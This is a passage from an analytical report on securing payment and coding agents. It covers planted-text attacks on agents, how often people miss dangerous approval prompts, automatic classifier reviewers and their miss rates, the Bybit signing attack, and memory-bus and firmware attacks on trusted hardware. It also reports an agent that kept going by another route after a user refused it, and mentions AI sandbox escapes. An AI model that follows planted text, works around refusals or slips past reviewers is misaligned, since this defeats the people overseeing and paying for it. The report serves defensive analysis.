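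The assumption about enforcement is also optimistic, because AP2 still relies largely on the agent not to use a single-payment mandate twice. And a spending limit restricts only spending, so it would not have prevented the leak of another customer's data in *Whispers of Wealth*, and it would not limit the damage if an agent published a harmful software package.

When the user is present and approves a finished order, they cannot lose more than the price on the screen, but a bad purchase within that limit will still go through unless they notice the problem before approving it.

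For purchases made while the user is absent, AP2 allows a mandate to list acceptable products by identification number. If the user wants one particular pair of shoes and lists only that pair, a planted product description will have no effect. But when the user wants the agent to find good shoes, the agent has to propose the list, possibly after reading the attacker's description. AP2 lets a merchant call the user back when the request does not name a specific product, in which case the decision returns to a person here too.

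### How much can users specify beforehand?

Sambrook and Sovio's results and the invoice mandates point to the same trade-off. A few lines of code can enforce the user's request if it names the exact action, but if the user can give only limits, code enforces those and the agent decides everything within them. With a request such as "deal with my inbox", code has almost nothing to check the agent's actions against, so safety depends on a model or a person recognising a bad action.

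People want agents partly for work they cannot specify in advance. A monthly payment to a known landlord is easy to specify, but a standing order at the bank already handles it without an agent. An agent saves time by reading an unfamiliar invoice and working out whom to pay, but a planted email can deceive it during that same task.

The sceptics are therefore right that a valid signature does not by itself show what the user wanted. Signatures can still protect against misled agents, because a signature on a specific account number stops the attack in the invoice example. The remaining dispute is about how much everyday work resembles that case, and there is little evidence on this. Sambrook and Sovio cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing, open-ended tasks on which each of the ten defences tested was either insecure or too restrictive. The tests of CaMeL showed that fixing an agent's steps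 in advance has a drawback, but a model wrote those plans, and nobody asked users what they could have specified themselves.

An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would recruit several hundred people who already use agents for mail, bills or code, and follow their ordinary tasks for a month. Before the agent read anything, separate software would prompt the user to set whatever limits they could, such as the payee's account, a maximum amount, the people the agent may write to or the files it may change. The agent would then work on copies of the user's accounts, so no money moved. In a random half of the tasks, attackers who knew the limits would plant text for the agent to read and revise it when it failed.

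Afterwards, the users would judge which actions they had wanted, using checked account numbers so that a false invoice could not fool them too. The researchers would count how many tasks the agent finished without coming back to the user, and how many unwanted actions stayed within the limits. They would also record how long people spent writing the limits, since a mandate is no use if writing it takes longer than paying the bill. They would need to weight the results by the money or harm at stake, because one house deposit sent to a thief outweighs twenty correctly paid phone bills. The analysis should treat each user as one unit, to avoid the problem with repeated runs in Sambrook and Sovio's figures.

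If people could set the account and amount in advance for most of the money they move, hashes and mandates would remove most of the risk from planted text, and users would have few requests left to check. Signatures would add little protection beyond the spending cap if people mostly wrote limits like "up to 500 euros, anyone".

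## Do people check what they approve?

Most of the proposals, including CaMeL, mandates and Sambrook and Sovio's key broker, leave some decisions to a person. Sambrook and Sovio's experiment had no human participants, but other researchers have tested people making such decisions, on phones and more recently with agents.

### Attention to app permissions

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory find and install an app on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the permission list existed. Among the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered three questions about what particular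 permissions allow.

The questions were strict, and one tested whether people knew that permission to read a calendar does not include permission to edit it. By a looser standard, 24% of the laboratory participants understood permissions reasonably well, and 20% could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. That could work for an app with a million users, but nobody else will review one user's payment of 480 euros.

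### Noticing that an agent has been misled

Few experiments have studied altered payment details. In the closest one, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each did three of nine office and everyday tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. One task was to choose transport for a trip, and a poisoned tool description made the agent inflate one seller's price to favour another. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

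Of the people who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so the software had already located the problem, yet three quarters of the people who saw it reported nothing odd. Expertise did not help. With the single notice, 6.8% of people with advanced technical skills noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of everyone else.

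The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the low overall rate. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table lists 183, 60 and 60. In a group of 60, the difference between 20% and 25% is three people. The tasks also didn't involve the participants' own money.

People check more carefully when something visibly breaks. Participants in the exploratory part of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, said that failures could "snap" them back into checking. A payment to the account ending in 9052 would not prompt them to check, because the bank would report that it had gone through.

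### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents provide the most data because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

A careful reviewer will approve nearly every request if nearly every request is safe, so an acceptance rate of 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

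The experiment also provides evidence on habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal after seeing it repeatedly. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation may not explain all of that fall, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, approval would be a strong defence only if real users were several times more careful than the testers.

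A browser game produced much better results. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the disk. But they approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. They also refused harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. The game and Anthropic's test used different people and commands, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people check better when they expect to find something.

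Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

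Refusing requests may not be enough to keep an agent within limits either. One professional interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Anthropic's automatic reviewer

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. It launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without approval. A second model acts as a classifier and decides whether to allow riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read, so planted text cannot reach it directly. When it blocks an action,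 the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17%, usually because it treated a vague request as consent. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted text succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 5.83% when Codex's own automatic reviewer was on.

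In Anthropic's test, having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little protection. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused six of those.

This classifier, like any AI judge, would struggle with the invoice because it has no account number from the user and no access to the emails. A cautious classifier would block both the right and the wrong payment and send the decision back to the user.

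### The Bybit theft

The largest known failure of human approval did not involve an AI agent. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether in a wallet that required signatures from three of six authorised people. On 21 February 2025, three executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Thirty minutes after chief executive Ben Zhou signed, Bybit's finance chief phoned him to say that the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. The FBI attributed the theft to hackers backed by North Korea.

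Nobody stole a signing key. The executives kept their keys in hardware wallets, but they prepared and viewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the site's code. Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, DL News reported. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered code did when it recognised Bybit's wallet:

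1. The web page showed the transfer that Bybit intended.
2. When an executive went to sign, the code saved a copy of that transfer and sent a different transaction to the hardware wallet.
3. The executive approved the request on the device, which signed the substitute.
4. The code put the original details back and attached the new signature to them, so the next executive also saw a normal transfer.

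The substitute transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but its destination was the attackers' program, and a field called `operation` had changed from 0 to 1. That change made Bybit's wallet run the program's code as if it were its own, instead of only sending the program a request. The code replaced the software that controlled the wallet, which let the attackers empty it.

It is well established that the web page showed the correct transfer, but less certain what the devices displayed. Zhou used a Ledger, a common brand of hardware wallet, and said afterwards that the address on the web page had looked right. Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack* quotes Zhou as admitting, "didn't check fully" on the Ledger. Rivas and colleagues had no record of the screens, so they recreated them. A device that supported Ethereum's format for structured messages would have listed the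 fields, including the unfamiliar destination, the `operation` value and a long string of hexadecimal digits. A device without that support would have required blind signing, in which the owner approves data that the device cannot translate. Neither screen would have shown in plain words that the transaction gave away control of the wallet.

Analysts disagree about how much blame the signers deserve. Cyfrin argues that carefully checking the destination and the `operation` field would have alerted them. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), considers the change nearly impossible for most users to detect. It estimates that checking properly, by comparing the data on two computers and the device, takes several minutes per transaction. Rivas and colleagues add that Bybit had previously approved a legitimate transaction with `operation` set to 1, so that value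 alone would not have looked wrong. The destination was the better clue, and the signers could have compared it with the address they expected.

The theft is therefore strong evidence against approving data that people can't read, but weaker evidence about a bank's prompt that shows an amount and an account number on a trusted display. Zhou's admission shows that a separate screen doesn't protect a signer who relies on the computer's screen instead.

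### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose an agent needs 200 approvals a day and the user spends 10 seconds on each, which takes about 33 minutes a day. If one bad request arrives each week for 50 weeks of the year and the user catches 90% of them, five get through each year.

The 90% figure is the weak assumption. The next table compares it with the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and with a setup where software handles routine requests and passes five a day to the user to review for a minute each.

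| Arrangement | Time per day | Bad requests the user sees in a year | Share the user catches | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves all 200 | 33 minutes | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| User approves all 200, as attentive as the testers | 33 minutes | 50 | 13.6% | 43 |
| User approves five, and the software passes on every bad request | 5 minutes | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| User approves five, and the software passes on 90% of bad requests | 5 minutes | 45 | 90% | 9 or 10 |

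Asking the user about five actions a day instead of 200 saves 28 minutes and gives the user six times as long for each. If one request in a five-day week is bad, it is then one of 25 rather than one of 1,000. Nobody has shown that people catch 90% of bad requests even then, but it is far more plausible than at the end of a list of 200. The drawback is that the user never sees a bad request that the software has sorted wrongly.

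A misled agent is more likely to get a refused request approved if it can rephrase the request and try again. If the user has a 10% chance of missing the problem each time, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. After the user refuses a payment, the system should therefore block further attempts until the user has looked into it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

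This arithmetic is the main argument for sorting requests by risk, and users' behaviour gives it some support. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. People evidently read some prompts, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. Payments can be simple to sort, since a bank knows whether a customer has paid an account before. Sorting is much harder for code because a familiar command can run a script that the agent has just changed.

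Readable summaries address the problem that the Bybit signers faced. Under a proposed Ethereum standard, EIP-7730, a service's developers write a file that specifies how hardware wallets should display the service's transactions. A page of numbers then becomes a line such as "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC". Trail of Bits describes a process in which Ledger's security team reviews each file before the wallets use it. The user then has to trust the developers and reviewers instead of the website's description. For the invoice, the bank should write the summary, because it carries out the payment and has the record of earlier ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also state whether the user can undo the action, which would help people decide where to focus their attention.

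Spending limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but they have to measure the right quantity. The transaction that the Bybit executives signed moved zero tokens, so a cap on the amount would have let it through. A list of permitted destinations would have stopped it, provided the list was enforced by software the attackers did not control. Rivas and colleagues similarly suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed policies. After the theft, many companies claimed that their products would have prevented it. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* dismissed several of these claims but accepted that pre-approved addresses and enforced signing policies address the actual failure.

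A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check. Bybit discovered the theft because the money was missing, but no money would have been missing during a waiting period, so a second system would have had to read the pending transaction and raise the alarm. With the invoice, a day's delay before the first payment to a new account gives the user time to phone the supplier, and does little harm unless the bill is overdue.

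A second approver needs a separate source of information, such as the supplier's original contract. If two people each miss 10% of bad requests independently, only 1% get past both. Bybit required three signatures, but the extra two gave no protection because all the signers relied on the same altered website.

The best measurements are of automatic reviewers, though most come from a company that sells one. Fatigue doesn't affect these reviewers, and in Anthropic's test the classifier performed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

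People also have knowledge that no reviewing software has. For example, a user who spoke to the supplier that morning may know whether it has really changed banks. If the agent pays routine bills under a mandate and the bank interrupts only for new accounts, the user might see a prompt like this every few months: "Pay 480 euros to the account ending in 9052? You have paid this supplier eleven times, always to the account ending in 4417." Li and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a warning should interrupt the user and make checking easy. Here the user can check with one phone call to the number on an old invoice rather than the one in the email.

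## Does the hardware hold?

A warning about a new account number helps only if the phone shows what the bank sent and nobody else can use the key that signs the reply. Both conditions depend on hardware, which is much easier to defeat for someone who can open the machine. The operator of a rented server already has that access, while a thief must first get hold of the user's phone. Since 2025, researchers have shown how cheaply an attacker with physical access to a server can break the trusted execution environment (TEE) in which a cloud agent might run.

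### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a module to record or disturb the encrypted traffic. In all four attacks below, the attacker also controls the server's ordinary software.

| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Protections affected | Main result |
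|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Read and changed protected memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Copied an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory; Nvidia's indirectly | Copied an Intel attestation key and a signing key from an AMD machine |
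| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forged an attestation on Intel TDX |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

WireTap and TEE.fail only record traffic. They work because the encryption is deterministic:

*c* = Enc(*K*, address, data)

The same data at the same address always give the same *c*, so an attacker who can't decrypt anything can still recognise a value that comes up again. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this against the Intel program that certifies attestation keys. While signing, the program looks up entries in a table, and the entries it picks depend on a secret number *k* that it uses only once. By matching the encrypted entries, the researchers worked out *k* from a single signing operation. In ECDSA, the signature scheme involved, a signature consists of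 two public numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* · *sk*) mod *n*

where *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve this for the private key *sk*.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks take under 45 minutes and about 15 minutes respectively, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

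Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. Intel dropped this variation on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Battering RAM and DDRop change what the processor reads. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. It does this only after the machine has started, so it gets past the checks that Intel and AMD run at start-up (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop stops a write from reaching memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot tell that they are out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property freshness. The attacker needs one short visit to install the board and does the rest in software.

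### A valid quote for software that isn't running

An operator who has copied the attestation key can sign a quote containing any measurement. Suppose the operator runs an altered agent that always pays the account ending in 9052, but signs a quote containing the published agent's measurement. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurement matches, so the bank encrypts the payment key for the altered agent.

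The altered agent doesn't need a TEE, because a stolen key works on any computer. The TEE.fail researchers forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running the workload without protection. Spina and colleagues propose tying the graphics processor's quote to the main processor's, but this helps only if the main processor's quote is genuine.

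DDRop produces a similar result without stealing a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode protects other customers' machines from tampering, but it doesn't prevent this forgery.

A chip maker can revoke a stolen key once somebody knows about the theft. But the theft may never be noticed, because Battering RAM leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven (2025), where some of the attack's developers work.

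### Intel's and AMD's threat models

Intel and AMD both reply that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel (2025) points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and says that the encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. Intel keeps that position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD has sometimes done more than its threat model requires. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that also needs physical access. But that flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update, whereas Intel has told researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption in existing chips.

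The problem with this reply is that customers buy the technology so they don't have to trust the operator, and an operator that owns the building can always arrange physical access.

How much this matters depends on the operator. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, so a stranger would struggle to attach an interposer to a server there. In a large cloud, a TEE still protects against most outsiders and against employees who have access to the software but not the physical servers. It gives little protection against the company itself, and even less against a small hosting firm or a hobbyist with a server at home.

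A bank therefore needs to know where a chip is as well as what it is running, and an ordinary quote doesn't include the location. According to the same post, Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a machine is in its cloud. Google did not yet do this for its Intel and AMD virtual machines but was reportedly working on it. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Jin and colleagues used for their chatbot, come with a statement signed by Amazon, but they lack Intel- or AMD-style memory encryption and so don't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Intel has published a format that lets any hosting company vouch for the chips it controls, but the tools for it had not shipped when the post appeared.

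### Software attacks on AMD servers in 2026

Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no interposer, so the out-of-scope reply doesn't cover them. In January, CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) described a flaw that threatens the integrity of protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. Another flaw, Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports.

Mior, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich presented in November, is the clearest case. SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory, which a security processor on the chip fills in at start-up. As The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains, the researchers diverted those writes to a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table remained unprotected. The researchers could then read and change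 a protected machine's memory, and they succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless one.

The Mior attack requires control of the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware. Under AMD's threat model, both may be hostile, so the attack is in scope. AMD has released a fix. The researchers tested only one processor, from the newest of the three generations they think may be affected.

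Skyfall, published the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from data left in a test machine's processor cache. The team had modified the machine to pause at the right moment, but says a real attacker could step through the program instead.

Intel has had similar problems. Its *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host infers secrets from a protected machine's pattern of memory use. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its guidance, so each agent's developer has to apply that guidance correctly.

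### A user's own phone or security key

None of these attacks was designed for phones or security keys, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop. The table covers the four attackers from the start of the report in both settings.

| Attacker | Key in the user's own phone or security key | Agent in a TEE on a rented server |
|---|---|---|
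| Plants text | The chip signs whatever a misled agent gets approved, though a phone user can read the order and refuse | The hardware doesn't help |
| Runs malicious code on the same machine | Can request signatures but should not be able to copy the key | Needs a flaw such as Skyfall if it runs outside the TEE; can use the agent's key if it runs inside |
| Controls a service or the network | Nonces and signed service names stop most attacks | The same, unless the attacker has a stolen attestation key |
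| Runs the computer | Usually the user; a thief also has to get past the PIN or fingerprint | Can install an interposer or exploit the firmware, then read memory or forge attestations |

Personal computers are less reassuring than that column suggests. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* that new flaws cut the time needed to try every six-digit PIN for Windows disk encryption from 19 years to 20 days. That is one guess every 1.7 seconds instead of one every ten minutes. At the same speed, trying every eight-digit PIN would take about five and a half years. Some of the affected AMD machines probably need new start-up firmware, and those with a certain Winbond memory chip need new hardware.

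Twenty days still gives an owner time to notice that a laptop is missing and ask the bank to reject its key. A cloud customer has no comparable warning, because the server stays in place during an attack.

An owner can also lose a protection without an attack. Constantin (2026), in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*, reported that a firmware update had silently switched off memory encryption on AMD's consumer processors, and AMD would not explain why.

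### Failures above the chip

An attacker who controls the operating system can bypass the key broker and send signing requests directly to the chip, even if the chip is intact. Sambrook and Sovio measured 341 milliseconds per signature on a TPM, and at that rate the attacker could collect about 10,500 signatures in an hour. If the key requires a touch for each signature, the attacker can collect them only as often as the user can be tricked into touching it.

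On a server, the bank also depends on an up-to-date list of acceptable software. If the list still includes last year's version of the agent runtime, an operator can install that version, exploit a known flaw in it and pass every check. But removing old versions too early locks out honest operators who have not yet updated their machines.

AMD's chips derive a different attestation key for each firmware version, which is meant to stop a machine with old firmware from passing for an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that defeats this protection on AMD's EPYC Milan processors by extracting the secret seed from which the chip derives those keys. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for a version that the machine isn't running. With such a chip, a bank can't rely on rejecting old firmware versions and would have to reject the chip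 itself.

Fixes arrive slowly. Researchers reported the Fabricked flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's first firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December. Server makers then have to release their own versions, and cloud companies have to install them. In an earlier talk on SGX, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advised developers to assume it would break again and called for faster, automatic updates.

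Short-lived credentials limit the damage if a machine has to pass the latest check before each renewal, as Spina and colleagues suggest. They don't protect against a forged quote that the bank still accepts.

### AI and the size of the trusted base

Slow fixes become more dangerous as AI systems get better at finding flaws. The escapes that METR reported in August strengthen the case for putting less software in the trusted computing base. They involved software isolation, so they are not evidence that an AI agent can extract a key from a security chip.

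A rough calculation shows why. The number of flaws that an attacker can expect to find is

lines of code × flaws per line × share of flaws found

If serious flaws occur once per 10,000 lines of code, an attacker who finds 10% of them would expect to find 0.27 in AgenTEE's 27,000 lines and 3 in an ordinary hypervisor's 300,000. If AI raises the share found to 50%, the figures become 1.35 and 15.

A small base is not safe by itself against a much better attacker, but defenders can check all of it with the same tools the attacker uses. If they remove 90% of the flaws before release, the expected number left for the attacker to find in the small base falls to about 0.14. This calculation uses an invented flaw rate and leaves out the hardware. TEE.fail exploited the type of encryption chosen for the hardware, which no review of the software above it would have fixed.

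The signature schemes have held up better than the hardware. As of early December 2026, nobody was known to have used AI to break ECDSA or any other widely used signature scheme. TEE.fail recovered ECDSA keys by observing a computer as it used them, without breaking the mathematics of ECDSA.

### Evidence for high-value use

For a phone or security key, the most useful evidence would be published attempts by independent laboratories to copy the signing key from a stolen device, with the time and cost of each attempt. A bank could then compare those times with how quickly customers report a loss. The bank would also need to show that it can block a lost key within minutes. A key that takes a specialist two weeks to extract is good enough for large payments if customers usually report the loss within a day.

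A rented server needs stronger evidence, because one successful attack can expose many customers. If a server runs agents for 2,000 people and each has signed a mandate for 500 euros, an attacker with $1,000 of equipment could try to take a million euros. Before relying on the server's attestation for such sums, a bank should require a signed statement from a known operator about where the chip is, a record of how quickly that operator installs firmware fixes, and processors whose memory encryption has survived outside tests with an interposer. A large cloud company could provide the first two now.

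The third needs new chips. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon, but an interposer sits outside the chip, between it and the memory. Server processors would need encryption that varies with every write and detects old data. SGX once did this on personal computers, but servers would need it for a terabyte of memory. Until such chips exist, a bank can let the cloud agent prepare a 50,000-euro order and require the customer's phone to sign it.

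## Who controls the trust anchor?

The customer's phone can sign that order only if the bank accepts the phone. A bank that checks attestations accepts devices whose certificates trace back to a root key, which signs the certificates below it. The phone's owner never holds this key. Google holds the root key for Android phones, and Intel and AMD hold the root keys for their server chips.

The root key determines which chips count as genuine. Someone also has to decide which software is acceptable on those chips, and each bank or shop decides whether to require attestation. Any of these decisions can lock out users, even those who keep their signing keys in their own possession.

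### The criticism of trusted computing

This worry is older than AI agents. In the early 2000s the Trusted Computing Group, an alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM, promoted a security chip for PCs that could attest to the software a machine was running. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that the chip would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Owners could switch the chip off, but *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) pointed out that it would then withhold the keys they needed to open protected files or use a bank account. Stallman's 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* objected that the machine would hold keys its owner could not see, and called the plan "treacherous computing".

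Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the digital-rights group EFF, accepted that the hardware would stop real attacks and objected mainly to remote attestation. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by making other browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would make that impossible. Schoen proposed an "Owner Override" that would let an owner sitting at the machine make the chip attest to any software they chose. A virus could not use the override, so a bank could still detect changes the owner didn't know about.

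Supporters replied that the chip was a neutral tool. *TCPA rebuttal*, whose author was "not speaking for IBM", compared the criticism to calls to ban encryption because terrorists might use it. That is a fair defence of the chip, but it doesn't answer the objection about market power. If a large enough service demands attestation, customers cannot realistically refuse.

Anderson thought that by 2008 users might find the consequences of switching the chip off intolerable. That did not happen on PCs, and in a 2015 postscript Stallman judged the chips then in use harmless. By 2022 he had changed his mind, because newer chips supported remote attestation and some banking apps refused to run on modified versions of Android. Anderson's prediction about bank accounts largely came true, though on phones rather than PCs.

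For agents, the Owner Override has a drawback that mattered less in 2003. On a laptop, it would let users modify their agents and still satisfy the bank. On a rented server, the owner is the cloud operator, who could alter the agent runtime and still attest that it was the published version. Schoen acknowledged that the override would prevent people from trusting a computer while distrusting its owner, which is what the user of a cloud agent needs to do. Stallman's stricter rule, that a loyal computer should reject remote attestation altogether, has the same problem. *Tied to the mast* (2014), a response to that rule, called this part of it "a little murkier" than the rest.

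### Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023, four Google engineers proposed bringing attestation to websites. Under their plan, a site would ask the browser for a token. An attester, usually the maker of the operating system, would check the device and sign a verdict together with a hash of the request. The site would verify the signature and decide whether to trust the visitor.

In *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) wanted to help sites detect fake ad views, hijacked accounts and malicious copies of banking apps. Sites already look for these by fingerprinting, or collecting enough details about a browser to recognise it almost uniquely. A short signed verdict could reveal much less about the user than fingerprinting does.

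The engineers knew that sites might turn away browsers without a token, so they considered a holdback, in which the system would withhold the token from a small share of honest visitors. If the share were 5%, a shop that rejected everyone without a token would lose 5% of its good customers. But a fraudster could also send no token and pass for one of those honest visitors. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, acknowledged this in the public discussion and reported that anti-fraud companies expected less benefit with holdbacks. Rick Byers, who works on Chrome's open-source project, Chromium, but was not on the proposal's team, replied that the same weakness existed for any browser that didn't support the system.

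This exchange revealed a conflict that better engineering could not remove, because a token reliably stops fraudsters only if sites exclude people without one, some of whom are honest. EFF's *WEI?* warned that sites would block unapproved systems and that new browsers would find it harder to compete. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to withdraw the proposal and noted that attackers can cheaply hire people with genuine devices. Google dropped the proposal that November and planned a narrower test for media embedded in Android apps, according to Android Developers Blog's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023).

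### Google's Play Integrity

Android apps already had a similar system. Android Developers' *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes how an app's developer can check that a request comes from an unmodified app, installed by Google Play, on a device that Google has certified.

The security case for Play Integrity is strong for payments. Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, explain that Play Integrity can report missing security updates, known malware, and programs that could record the screen, draw over it or control the device. Malicious code could use these abilities to show a customer false payment details. Google found that apps using Play Integrity's features had 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Some of that difference may come from other precautions those developers take. Google advises developers to study the results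 before blocking anyone and to help legitimate users who fail the check.

People who replace their phone's operating system bear much of the burden. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's app stopped letting owners control their cars from phones running GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra security. Volkswagen replied that its app relies on "certified Android standards".

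GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* describes an alternative in which a bank can add GrapheneOS's published key fingerprints to its list of acceptable systems. This works because Android's hardware attestation includes the fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system at start-up. GrapheneOS argues that app developers who refuse to do this are enforcing Google's business interests, not security.

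A bank that accepts more systems has to assess each one and keep its list up to date, work that Google otherwise does for everyone. But Google's exclusion of a system doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says only that Google cannot give assurances about uncertified devices.

Even with GrapheneOS's method, the phone's hardware certificate still traces back to Google's root key. The bank decides which software to accept, but Google still certifies the chips. The bank can reduce this dependence by storing a phone's key after the first check and requiring the same key afterwards.

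Agents make Google's decisions matter to more people. An agent that operates other apps through Android's accessibility service has the same powers as the malware that Play Integrity checks for. The check automatically exempts genuine accessibility tools, so Google's classification could determine whether a user's agent and banking app can run together. Ganesan's assurance levels create a similar problem, because a bank that accepts only AL3 may shut out an agent on the user's own laptop.

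### Amazon, Muse and the Personal Agent Protocol

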